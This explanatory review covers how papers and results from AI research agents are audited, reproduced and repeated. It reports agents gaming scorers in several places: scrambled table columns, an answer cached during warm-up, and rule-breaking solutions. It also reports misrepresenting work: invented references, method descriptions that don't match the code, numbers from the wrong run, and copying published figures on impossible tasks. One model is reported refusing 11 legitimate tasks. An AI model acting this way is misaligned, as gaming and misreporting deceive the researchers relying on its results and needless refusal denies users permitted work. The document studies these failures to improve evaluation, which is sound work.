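They found good support for part of one hypothesis, which named two genes whose activity before irradiation would predict how breast cancer cells respond. Across 16 cell lines, CDO1's activity correlated at 0.70 with the strength of one part of the response, and only 0.39% of random genes correlated as strongly. The other gene, OGT, correlated at 0.23 with a different part, and 34% of random genes correlated as strongly.

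The second result was uncertain. Kosmos had proposed that the average activity of 12 genes could predict whether prostate cancer returns after radiotherapy. Among 248 patients, this average ranked patients by time to recurrence with an accuracy score of 0.613, where 0.5 is guessing. Fewer than 2% of random 12-gene sets ranked them as accurately. But 37% of random sets had an estimated effect on a patient's risk at least as large as that of the proposed genes.

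The third hypothesis was that the activity of DNA-damage genes before irradiation predicts how strongly a cell later switches on the genes controlled by the protein p53. Nusrat and Nusrat classed it as false. The data covered four cell lines and showed a weak negative correlation, and 76% of random gene sets gave one at least as strong. "Unsupported" would be more accurate. Four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 ways, so even a perfect correlation in either direction would occur by chance one time in twelve.

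The evidence for the CDO1 finding is also weaker than it looks, because Nusrat and Nusrat tested it on the same dataset that Kosmos had used to propose it. If 0.39% of genes do as well as CDO1, a search through 10,000 genes would find about 39 that do, so the strength of the result depends on how many genes Kosmos considered. New cell lines would provide a stronger test. Three hypotheses are also too few to estimate how often Kosmos is right.

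### The Chain-of-Evidence audit

The experts who evaluated Kosmos asked whether its statements were true. An auditor can also check where the statements came from. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues at Google, 2026) proposed a standard called Chain-of-Evidence, which requires every claim to be traceable to a source through recorded steps. The team used it to audit 75 papers written by five research agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each agent had written three papers on each of five computing problems, such as routing data cheaply between cloud providers. Every problem came with an official program for scoring solutions.

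The first of the audit's four parts is to rerun the scores. A language model finds the main score in the paper, and the auditors run the submitted solution five times with the official scoring program. The reported score passes if it is within 1% of the reruns' average or within three standard deviations of it, whichever is larger. One paper reported 3,311 where the reruns averaged 3,214, a 3% gap that was just outside the tolerance. The auditors skipped one of the five problems in this part because its score depends on hardware speed, which left 12 papers per agent.

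Next, AI judges check each solution for violations of the task's rules, such as hard-coded answers or tricks that exploit the scoring program. A paper fails if at least three of five judges flag it. The auditors also look up every reference in academic databases and count it as invented if they find no matching publication. Finally, AI judges compare the paper's description of its method with the code. They allow simplifications, but not a description of a fundamentally different algorithm.

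| Agent | Score reproduced | Broke the task's rules | Invented references | Method matched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
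| All | 42 of 60 | 11 of 75 | 66 of 1,115 | 39 of 75 |

Invented references seem to be the easiest of these problems to prevent. DeepScientist and AI-Researcher wrote references from the model's memory, while the two agents that invented none took theirs from database searches. AutoResearchClaw's three flagged references were the same entry in three papers. The entry was a real publication with the wrong title, copied from a list that the agent's developers had supplied. The check only establishes that a publication exists, so an agent can still pass it by citing a real paper for a claim that isn't in it.

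Mismatches between method and code were much more common. AutoResearchClaw did worst because its writing stage had no access to the logic of the solution, so it made up a method from the experiment's records. The paper that reported 3,311 described an algorithm called STAR with a fast way of estimating costs and a compact way of detecting conflicts, but the code contained neither.

The one mismatch for ScientistOne, Google's own agent, was a paper that described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model. The code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), which announced the audit in July, used the same phrase as an example of what the rival agents had done.

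Some comparisons between agents are unfair. Most of AI Scientist-v2's rule violations arose from how the auditors adapted it to these tasks. Its instructions were to try several settings, so it ran the official scoring program itself to find the best one. Meng and colleagues advise leaving this agent out of comparisons on rule violations and on method and code.

The audit also missed violations that the auditors knew about. One task was to rearrange a table so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier work when reading the rows. Three agents did this by moving values into the wrong columns. The scoring program checked the number of rows and characters but not the columns, so the scrambled tables passed. Enough judges flagged AI-Researcher's paper for it to fail, but only two of five flagged DeepScientist's and one of five flagged ScientistOne's, so both counted as clean.

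People reviewed every failure that the first three checks flagged and a sample of the verdicts on method and code. Nobody searched systematically for failures the audit missed, so the true failure rates are probably higher. The audit also doesn't test whether a paper's conclusion follows from its results, although the Chain-of-Evidence standard requires this. Kosmos did worst on interpretation.

### A number from the wrong run

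Four of AI Scientist-v2's seven failures on the score check were misattributions. One was on Prism, a task about dividing language models among graphics processors. The agent's chosen solution scored 22.79, but its paper reported 25.39, which is 11% better. Meng and colleagues traced the higher number to an ablation, in which the agent had altered one component. The stage that wrote the paper had received summaries of all the experiments and used a score from the wrong one. Such errors can also understate the agent's result, as in another of the four papers, which reported a score 4.7% too low.

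An auditor who searches the agent's files for 25.39 will find it and may conclude that the paper is correct. Rerunning the chosen solution gives 22.79 and exposes the error, but it requires working code and doesn't show where 25.39 came from. To learn that, the auditor has to find the run that produced 25.39 and compare it with the run the paper describes.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) checked 256 numbers against the evidence for them. The numbers came from 18 papers that AI agents had written for *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark of open research problems. For each number, an annotator read the surrounding text and the three closest matches from the agent's result files, and could consult other files. A second annotator independently labelled 48 of the numbers, and the two agreed on 94% of them.

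| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | the files give this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| Wrong source | the value occurs only for a different experiment, metric, run or statistic | 47 |
| Not found | nothing in the files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | a setting or an extraction error | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 had the wrong source. The sample contained too many numbers that an automatic checker had already approved, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%. One paper reported a standard deviation from a different experiment as the error of a new method. Another credited the new method with the baseline's result of 0.9992. A third presented the result of a single run as the average of three.

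Searching an agent's files for the value alone catches few unsupported numbers. In the two sets of papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled, such a search accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. The files can contain thousands of values, so a wrong number will often match one by accident. When the researchers slightly altered reported numbers to make them wrong, 88% still matched a value in the files.

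This also makes the four-in-five figure less certain. If most wrong numbers match something by accident, many invented numbers will too, and an annotator may label them "wrong source". For example, one paper reported a multiplier of 1.57, and the only match was a log line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. The multiplier may not have come from the log. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe only a few matches as unrelated in this way, and cases like the baseline result look like real mix-ups. Misattribution is therefore probably common in these papers, but the labels aren't enough to tell exactly how much more common it is than invention.

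### Checking context as well as value

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built an automatic checker that compares the words around a number with the labels in the agent's files. It uses no language model and always gives the same verdict on the same files. It works as follows:

1. Extract every number in the paper that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. Record the surrounding text, or the row, column and caption if the number is in a table.
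2. List the values in the agent's result files together with their labels, such as column headings and file names. Leave out the paper itself, the code and any notes, because a number written there is no evidence that an experiment produced it.
3. Find the values that round to the reported number, ignoring large blocks of raw data.
4. Score how well the labels of each match fit the text around the number, and keep the best score.
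5. Repeat the search with ten decoys, which are the same number raised or lowered by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 in its last decimal place.
6. Certify the number if its score is at least 0.12 and no decoy scores as high.

The score in step 4 is

score = shared / (√all × √text)

where "shared" is the number of meaningful words that appear both in the text and in the labels, "all" is the number of different words in the two combined, and "text" is the number in the text alone. Dividing by these terms stops long, generic labels from fitting everything.

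In one paper, the checker certified an entropy of 0.8749. The best match was 0.87487, labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits", which scored 0.38, higher than any decoy. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify the result. The annotators had independently labelled the first number traceable and the second wrong-source.

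The misattributed Prism score shows how the method can fail. Suppose the text around 25.39 has 12 meaningful words and the labels of the ablation result have eight. If "score" is the only shared word, there are 19 different words in total, and the match score is 1 / (√19 × √12), or 0.07, so the checker correctly does not certify the number. If the labels also contain "Prism", two words are shared and the match score is 2 / (√18 × √12), or 0.14, which is above the threshold. The checker could then certify a number from the wrong run. The decoys would not necessarily prevent this, because 25.39 is a real result and 25.37 or 25.41 may not appear anywhere.

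Such mistakes were rare in the labelled papers. The checker certified 85 of the 211 real claims, and annotators had found 78 of those 85 traceable, a precision of 92%. Almost all of that precision comes from comparing the words. The decoys protect against accidental matches, reducing the share of deliberately wrong numbers that the checker certified from 18.9% to 1.3%.

The drawback is that the checker would certify only about 23% of the numbers in a typical paper from this benchmark, leaving a person to check the rest. Of the 126 claims it declined to certify, annotators traced 80 to a proper source, so treating "not verified" as "false" would be wrong more often than right. Often the checker had found the correct entry, but the sentence contained several results and the extra words lowered the score. In other cases, a badly labelled value or a log line scored higher than the true source.

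A language model works well alongside the checker. Given the same evidence as the annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, far more than the checker, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, whereas the checker accepted seven. Among claims that had not been used to tune the checker, both accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran the checker on 99 papers from the benchmark. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, and between 8% and 17% in those of each of the other seven agents. They conclude that the gap reflects how traceable the numbers are, because in the labelled sample the checker found about half of the traceable numbers for every agent. But if the checker found only half of Astra's traceable numbers, it could not have certified 76% of all the numbers in Astra's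 papers. It probably recognises a larger share of Astra's traceable numbers than of other agents', perhaps because Astra labels its results more clearly, so the true difference in traceability may be smaller than the gap in certification rates.

Agents can avoid much of the problem by recording where their results come from as they write. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest inserting numbers from the result files instead of retyping them. ScientistOne links each number in its draft to a specific log line, and a program checks that the two agree. Across its 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers matched, and Meng and colleagues found at most four real errors among the other 12. However, the program accepts differences of up to 5%, and an error of that size can hide a small improvement or make one appear where there was none.

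### Traceable numbers from bad experiments

Eigner and colleagues separate a claim from the artefact that someone checks, such as a script or a formal proof. If the script tests something other than what the paper claims, a passing result is correct but irrelevant to the claim. *Beyond the Text* gives examples from 96 agent-written code repositories. The reported numbers could be reproduced in 33, but in eight of those the code did not match the claims. In one of the 96 repositories, a fall in error from 0.183 to 0.154 was credited to a technique that the code did not use.

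Code can do exactly what the paper describes and still run a flawed experiment. Seven of the 96 repositories had leaks, meaning that test data or answers had influenced training, tuning or the choice of random seed. A score from such an experiment can have a complete provenance record and reproduce exactly, yet still exaggerate how well the method works on new data. The false finding in the kidney study would also pass a provenance check.

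## Reproducing published research as a test

An agent can report its results faithfully and still have run a bad experiment. To test whether it can run a sound one, testers often have it repeat a published study so they can compare its result with the published one. Replica and Faraday use replication to train agents for the same reason.

Repeating a study can mean any of three tasks:

| Task | What the agent gets | What success shows | What it leaves open about the agent's own research |
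|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the code | the study's code and data | it can install software, fix faults and find the right number in the output | whether it could have designed the analysis |
| Rebuilding the study | the paper, without the code | it can turn a written description into a working experiment | whether it would notice a mistake without a published result to aim for |
| Replicating on new data | the paper, one claim and new data | it can judge whether a finding holds up | whether it can find questions and claims worth testing |

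The published number helps an agent detect its own errors. If a paper reports an accuracy of 0.8 and the agent gets 0.6, it has reason to look for a bug. In its own research, the agent has no such number to compare against, so the same bug would lead it to report 0.6 as a finding.

Rerunning or rebuilding a study on its original data also can't expose a flaw in that data, such as the batch effect in the kidney example.

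### Rerunning supplied code

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) contains 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest level, the agent gets a paper's code, data and README file, but no instructions for setting up the software. It has to get the code running and answer questions about the output, such as which group of patients had the highest median on a heart measurement.

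The benchmark's developers ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within the 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should fall. For three runs with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the standard formula gives *m* ± 4.97*s*. If the runs gave 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82, any answer from about 0.76 to 0.86 would be accepted. If all three runs give the same number, *s* is zero and only that number is accepted, so a tiny rounding difference counts as an error.

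Nobody noticed this problem while the best agents solved only about a fifth of the hard tasks. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Bench's own harness and 78% in Claude Code. The Princeton team then accepted eight answers that the grading program had wrongly rejected, and removed a task whose dataset was no longer online. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, these changes raised the Claude Code score to 95%.

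Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, searched the agents' logs for further problems. They found errors in 15 of the hard tasks, and 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file already in the package. The best agent solved all 39 tasks in their corrected version, and the next four missed one each. On 19 tasks drawn mainly from physics, engineering and economics, two agents had perfect scores. Rerunning well-packaged code is therefore close to a solved problem, although 39 successes out of 39 are still compatible with a true success rate of 91%.

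Scores still depend on the harness. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the corrected tasks in Codex but only 51% in the benchmark's own harness, where Opus 4.6 solved 100%. Agents succeeded 95% of the time when they repaired the original code and 68% of the time when they gave up on it and wrote their own version. In one failed run, GPT-5.4 couldn't find the input data, looked up the paper's results on the web and submitted a number from the wrong experimental condition.

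In repeated runs, the agents' stated confidence did not help identify such failures, because it separated right from wrong answers no better than chance. It averaged 32%, although the agents passed 93% of the time.

CORE-Bench takes its papers from a platform that requires authors to deposit code in a standard, runnable form, but most archives are messier. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, built 221 tasks from 54 papers in ordinary repositories. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 solved 93.4% of them. Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex solved 62.1%, although it had scored 97.4% on the corrected CORE-Bench. Codex often failed because software packages were missing or file paths existed only on the original author's computer.

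Agents can also save people time. Nadgir and colleagues had five members of their team reproduce results from 20 papers, and working without an agent took 2.11 times as long as working with one. They had no verified answers to compare their results with, so the study measured speed but not correctness.

### When the agent knows the expected result

Ten of the tasks that Alizadeh and colleagues built are impossible because the data or code is missing, and the correct response is to report this. Claude Code and Codex both did so every time when they had only the replication files. When they also had the paper, accuracy on these tasks fell to 63% for Claude Code and 90% for Codex. When they were wrong, they tended to take the expected number from the paper.

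Alizadeh and colleagues then added a prompt that encouraged the agents to try other defensible analyses and select the results closest to the published ones. Accuracy on the impossible tasks was 70% for Claude Code and 60% for Codex. The researchers present this as an effect of the prompt, but the agents also had the paper. Claude Code was slightly more accurate with the paper and the prompt than with the paper alone, and only Codex was less accurate. Access to the paper is therefore enough to explain Claude Code's errors, and the evidence that the prompt lowers accuracy comes from one agent and ten tasks.

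An agent may be able to recall a paper's results from its title alone. On the social science papers in CORE-Bench, Claude Code and Codex both scored 100% when they could see titles and authors' names. Without them, Claude Code solved 89% of the tasks and Codex 76%. Memory of published results may explain the drop, but removing the names may also have damaged some of the code packages, since Codex then failed to produce any answer for 17% of the tasks.

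For an independent check, an auditor can withhold the paper until the agent submits its result. This is possible only when the code is available, because without the code the agent needs the paper to rebuild the study.

### PaperBench and its tree of requirements

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave agents 20 machine-learning papers from a leading 2024 conference and had them write the code and run the experiments from scratch. With the papers' authors, they divided the work into 8,316 requirements, about 400 per paper, and arranged each paper's requirements as a tree. The root is the whole paper, the branches are its experiments, and the leaves are requirements narrow enough for an AI judge to mark as met or not met. Every item has a weight, and a branch's score is the weighted average of the items directly below it.

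In an invented example, a paper has a main experiment with weight 3 and an ablation with weight 1:

| Experiment | Requirement | Weight | Met | Share of the total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main (3) | the code implements the method | 2 | yes | 30% |
| | the experiment runs to the end | 1 | yes | 15% |
| | the result matches the paper | 2 | no | 30% |
| Ablation (1) | the code implements the variant | 1 | yes | 6.25% |
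| | the experiment runs to the end | 1 | no | 6.25% |
| | the result matches the paper | 2 | no | 12.5% |

The main experiment scores (2 + 1)/5 = 0.6 and the ablation scores 1/4 = 0.25. The whole paper scores (3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.25)/4, or 51%, even though the agent has reproduced none of the results. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses a cheaper version of the benchmark that grades only the code and doesn't run it. The same agent would score 100% on that version.

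In 2025 the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0% on PaperBench. On a subset of papers that people also attempted, machine-learning experts scored 41% and the best agent 27%. These results are now dated. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date. But the experts' 41% still shows that a score far below 100% doesn't by itself mean incompetence.

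### PaperBenchX

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), released in October, extends the idea beyond machine learning. It has 93 tasks in 12 research areas, including antennas, photonics, chemistry, materials science, biology and robotics. Each task concerns one claim from a published paper. The agent gets the paper, a description of the required evidence, and the specialised software that scientists in the field use. It has 4 to 72 hours to build a package that regenerates the evidence with a single command.

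The evaluators delete everything the agent's code has produced, run that command in a clean environment without internet access, and grade only the files that it creates. This stops agents from earning credit for saved numbers that their code can no longer produce. Fixed checks and an AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, then score each criterion between 0 and 1. A typical task has 38 criteria. With score *s* and weight *w* for each criterion, and weights that add up to 1, the task score is

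R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + ... + wₙsₙ

The partial score is the average of R over all tasks, and a task counts as fully reproduced if R is above 0.9. The criteria fall into three stages: modelling (the choice of scientific model and parameters), execution (running the simulation properly) and validation (whether the processed results support the paper's claim).

| Agent | Partial score | Full reproductions | Modelling | Execution | Validation |
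|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.08% | 13.98% (13 tasks) | 72.7% | 69.4% | 52.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.17% | 12.90% (12 tasks) | 71.0% | 69.9% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.07% | 9.68% (9 tasks) | 69.9% | 71.2% | 45.3% |
| Average of ten agents | 49.26% | 8.60% | 62.7% | 61.8% | 42.9% |

The order of the top two agents means little. Fable 5.1 refused 11 tasks, and its score on those comes from Claude Opus 5, which took over. GPT-5.6 Sol also graded its own work and that of another OpenAI model. But validation was the weakest stage for all ten agents, so grader bias toward particular models can't explain that weakness.

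### Why partial and full scores differ so much

A partial score adds up everything the agent got right across all tasks, while a full reproduction requires it to get nearly everything right on a single task. The stage averages suggest that validation makes up roughly two-thirds of the score. If so, an agent with perfect modelling and execution would still need more than 85% on validation to count as a full reproduction. In 304 runs, agents scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution, but they averaged only 58% on validation, and 53 of those runs were full reproductions.

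Validation scores suffer because one wrong early choice can spoil every result that depends on it, even when the agent keeps most of its credit for modelling and execution. One task was to simulate an eight-element smartphone antenna. Opus 5 ran large simulations that converged properly and reproduced several secondary measurements. GPT-6 Astra also completed its simulations, but it defined a critical length and never used it in the model. Neither agent met the paper's main target, which concerned how much signal the antenna reflects. They scored 41% and 44%.

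The ten agents' 80 full reproductions were also concentrated on the same 22 tasks, and no agent completed any of the other 71. An agent with a partial score of 59% therefore gets much further on some papers than on others. If it instead had an independent 59% chance of passing each criterion, it would reach the threshold on a task with 38 equally weighted criteria less than once in 100,000 attempts. Some areas were much easier than others, with average scores ranging from 34% for radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science.

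Independent errors better explain the gap between per-task and per-paper success in the social science tasks. Claude Code solved 93.4% of these tasks but got every task right for only 78.0% of the papers. With about 4.1 tasks per paper, independent errors would leave 0.934^4.1, or 76%, of papers with every task right.

Partial credit helps compare agents that would otherwise all score zero on a difficult task. The rate of complete reproductions is more useful to someone who wants to build on a reproduced result, because a partial reproduction may contain none of the evidence they need.

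### MLReplicate

Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026), in *MLReplicate*, judged whole manuscripts. They gave six research systems summaries of eight award-winning machine-learning papers, covering the hypotheses, experimental designs, measures and key findings. The systems produced 45 manuscripts, of which eight were too short to review. An automated review accepted ten of the other 37, and three human reviewers then read each of those ten.

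The average human ratings ranged from borderline reject to reject. Reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews. They knew AI had written the papers, which may have made them more suspicious. Most of the systems also ran on older models, GPT-4o or o3-mini, so the ratings are poor evidence about the agents of late 2026.

A more lasting problem is that readers can't easily tell whether an experiment took place. CycleResearcher, the only one of the six systems that runs no experiments, received slightly better ratings than the others and the fewest reports of fabrication (33%). Two of the eight source papers argue a position, so some of CycleResearcher's papers may not have needed experiments, but the ratings still don't show whether an agent reproduced anything.

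### Replicating a finding on new data

Most reproduction benchmarks contain only results that can be reproduced, so an agent that always confirmed the paper would get a perfect score. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using 39 studies that human teams in the SCORE programme had already tried to replicate. The teams replicated the finding in 20 studies and failed to in the other 19, so an agent that always confirmed the paper would be right 51% of the time.

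The agent works through the following steps:

1. Extract the claim, method and original result from the paper, and search the web for suitable new data.
2. Register a plan that states the hypothesis, data, method and analysis steps.
3. Run the analysis and fix any faults in the code.
4. Decide whether the new data show a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) describes registering a plan in advance as a standard of rigorous human research. Registration makes selective reporting easier to detect because anyone can compare the final analysis with the plan. Comparing run 018's abstract with the run's record similarly showed that the abstract was misleading.

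GPT-5 reached the same verdict as the human team in 30 of the 39 studies (77%). The rate was 67% for o3, 62% for GPT-4o and 49% for GPT-5-mini. With so few studies, GPT-5's true rate could plausibly be from 62% to 87%. All four models date from 2025 or earlier.

The agents did much worse at finding data. GPT-5 found at least one required source for 12 of the 19 studies whose new data were available online, and every required source for only three. This didn't affect its verdicts, because Nguyen and colleagues gave the agents the correct data before the analysis. In the main test, the agents also had existing analysis code, which they translated into Python where necessary. When GPT-5 had to write the code itself, its plans improved but its conclusions agreed less with those of the human teams. The 77% therefore measures GPT-5's performance on the later part of a replication, after people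 had done much of the preparation.

Agents could run the code successfully and still reach the wrong verdict. An AI judge gave GPT-5 and o3 about 95% for execution, well above their accuracy on the final verdict. Some Python translations ran without errors but produced different numbers from the original code.

### What a failed reproduction means

A reproduction can fail because the agent made a mistake, because the paper is wrong, or because the paper is right but leaves out something essential. Benchmark developers try to rule out the last two. They ran the original code themselves for CORE-Bench and the social science tasks, and experts completed every PaperBenchX task before an agent attempted it. A failure on those tasks therefore usually means the agent made a mistake.

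Outside a benchmark, the likelihood that a failed reproduction is the paper's fault depends on how good the agent is. In SCORE, 77% of papers that came with data and code could be reproduced precisely. Suppose an agent reruns 100 such papers and reproduces 78% of the reproducible ones, the rate Claude Code achieved with whole papers, and none of the others. It will fail on about 17 of the 77 reproducible papers and on all 23 of the others, so the paper is at fault in 23 of 40 failures, or 58%.

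Now suppose the agent has to rebuild the same studies from the text and succeeds on only 14% of the sound ones, which is GPT-6 Astra's full rate on PaperBenchX. It will fail on about 66 sound papers and the same 23 unsound ones, so only 26% of its failures will be on unsound papers. That is barely above the 23% of all the papers that are unsound, so a failure is almost no evidence that a paper is unsound.

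This calculation assumes that the agent never reports a match for a paper that doesn't reproduce. In the impossible social science tasks, agents given the paper sometimes reported such matches. To discourage this, the instructions for one PaperBenchX task on optical gratings require the agent to report a missing feature as unresolved and forbid it to fill the gap with values from the paper.

It is harder to tell an incomplete paper from a wrong one. If the paper omits a setting, the agent can try several reasonable values, and a match with the published result suggests the omission was the problem. But with enough attempts, one may match a false result by chance, and the search becomes the kind of selective reporting that the confirmatory prompt encouraged. The agent can reduce that risk by listing the values before it starts and reporting the result for each one.

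Even a perfect analysis of new data can fail to confirm a true finding. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, one replication in five will miss it. In ReplicatorBench, the agent and the human team analyse the same new data, so an unlucky sample affects both. Their agreement shows that the agent analysed the data as the experts did, but the original claim may be true even if both reject it.

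## Whether an agent's findings survive repetition

An agent's own finding has no published result to compare it with, but someone can still repeat the work and see whether the finding comes back. There are three ways to do this, and each needs different records:

| Kind of repetition | What stays the same | What a changed result reveals | What the original run has to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the finished code | code and data | missing files, uncontrolled randomness, or numbers the code never produced | code, data, software versions, random seeds |
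| Repeat the whole investigation | question, data, model and harness | the finding depended on chance in what the agent tried | exact model version, prompt, tools, time limit, and every attempt, including failed ones |
| Change reasonable analysis choices | question and data | the conclusion depended on a particular choice | each choice, the alternatives tried and their results, and whether the agent had seen the results when it chose |

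The exact model version can be hard to record. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) could access two OpenAI models only under undated names, so OpenAI might have changed them between experiments. Liu therefore repeated the original runs alongside the new ones and found similar results.

Repeating an investigation also mixes several sources of variation. *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026) separates variation in planning from variation in analysis. Its agent wrote 30 research plans from the same document, then repeated the analysis with the plan held fixed. The agent also retrieved different papers in different runs, which may partly explain why the plans differed.

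### Summarising repeated runs

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent. Over *k* runs,

probability of at least one success (pass@k) = 1 - (1 - p)^k

probability that all runs succeed (pass^k) = p^k

If an agent succeeds in 70% of runs, at least one of three independent runs will succeed 97.3% of the time (pass@3), and all three will succeed 34.3% of the time (pass^3). *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of operations research tasks, reports both measures alongside the average.

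The formulas apply to one task at a time. An agent that solves the same 70% of tasks every time and never solves the rest would score 70% on all three measures. Results in *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, are closer to this pattern than to each run succeeding independently by chance. Two agents each attempted 80 invented worlds three times. When an agent solved a world on its first attempt, 70% of its later runs on that world succeeded (49 of 70), compared with 6% when it had failed at first (16 of 250). Success depended mostly on the world, but agents did not always repeat a first success.

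A high pass@k is useful only if someone can tell which run succeeded. In *BIABench* (2026), which tests agents on biological image analysis, scores from three attempts at the same task differed by more than 0.2 points in 40% of agent–task pairs. Five of the six agents scored within 0.04 of one another on their best attempts, but up to 0.18 apart on their worst. It was hard to pick the best attempt without the correct answers. When the three attempts disagreed, the longest was the best in only 20 of 70 cases, no better than picking at random. In the 20 runs that an expert reviewed, the expert's rating of how well the agent had worked was also unrelated to whether its result was right.

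Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, measured how much results varied between repeated runs on 36 long engineering tasks, such as speeding up a program or improving a model. Seven models attempted each task three times. A program scored each result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting version and an expert's solution. The gap between the strongest and weakest models was 0.237 using each model's average score over the three runs of each task, but only 0.122 using its best. The weaker models could often reach good solutions but did so less consistently.

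An agent's best score does not show how consistently it performs. An agent that scores 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 in three runs has the same best score as one that scores 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, although their averages are 0.40 and 0.73. The best run may also be one that exploited the scoring. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro stored the answer to a calculation during the warm-up and returned it during the timed test. This contributed to an apparent gain of 0.620 in its best score, although the calculation itself was no faster.

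The harness mainly affected consistency. Moving Kimi-K2.7-Code from Claude Code to its own harness raised its average score by 0.055, while no model's best differed by more than 0.035 between harnesses. These runs took place in June and July 2026, and newer models have since replaced the leading ones, so the ranking is dated.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) reran Claude Opus 4.6 on six scientific benchmarks. Gains from engineering, such as choosing a stronger base model, varied little between runs, while gains from a new insight varied more. The paper argues that the best run matters most when the aim is discovery. This is reasonable if someone then tests the insight separately, since a useful method needs to be discovered only once. Without that test, a single high score is weak evidence that the insight caused it.

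Detecting small differences between agents takes many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of coding agents by Bjarnason and colleagues, in which detecting a gain of two percentage points took about nine runs of a 500-task benchmark and a gain of one point took about 36. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed because random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs.

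### Different conclusions from the same data

Variation is easy to see in an agent's scores, but its conclusions can vary too. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI analysts three datasets, each with a fixed hypothesis and a fixed quantity to estimate. One dataset came from an earlier study in which 29 human teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

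Across 4,946 runs, the AI analysts also disagreed. Their estimates of the relationship between watching television news and holding consistent political views ranged from negative to positive. The analysts chose different control variables, ways of combining survey years and methods of calculating uncertainty. An AI auditor rejected a third of all runs as invalid, but the results of the remaining runs still differed.

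The prompt also had a large effect. Some analysts were told that the hypothesis was implausible, while others were encouraged to look for support by p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one is significant. The share that supported the hypothesis differed between these two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made much less difference.

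In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), Miao, Pritchard and Zou obtained opposing conclusions by giving agents different political personas. They propose the m-value, which measures how unusual a result is among the analyses that agents might reasonably run on the same data. It is twice the share of those analyses whose results are at least as extreme in the same direction. A low m-value suggests that the author picked an unusual analysis, but the value depends on which agents and prompts were used to produce the comparison analyses. Adding agents with more extreme views can make the same result look ordinary.

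Newer models may no longer show the persona effect. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, repeated the test on data about immigration and support for the welfare state. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 agents with an anti-immigration persona reported significant negative effects, and 9 of 19 with a pro-immigration persona reported significant positive ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona. But their other experiments show that a model that ignores its persona can still choose analyses based on the results they produce.

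### How selective reporting produces false findings

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no real effect. Researchers often call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so a single valid test of a nonexistent effect has a 5% chance of a false positive. If an agent runs 30 independent tests and none of the effects is real, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is

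1 - 0.95^30 = 0.785, or about 79%.

If an agent runs 30 tests at a significance threshold of 0.05 and none of the effects exist, 1.5 tests will be significant on average. If the agent reports only one of these, its p-value looks the same as one from a study that ran a single test. Rerunning the code reproduces the p-value exactly, and a provenance check traces it to a test the agent ran, so the reader also needs to know about the other 29 tests to interpret it.

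The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 30 tests, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.0017, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. Without the correction, 30 independent tests would have a 79% chance of producing at least one false positive. An agent's tests on one dataset usually overlap, so the chance is often lower, but agents can easily run hundreds of tests, which raises it.

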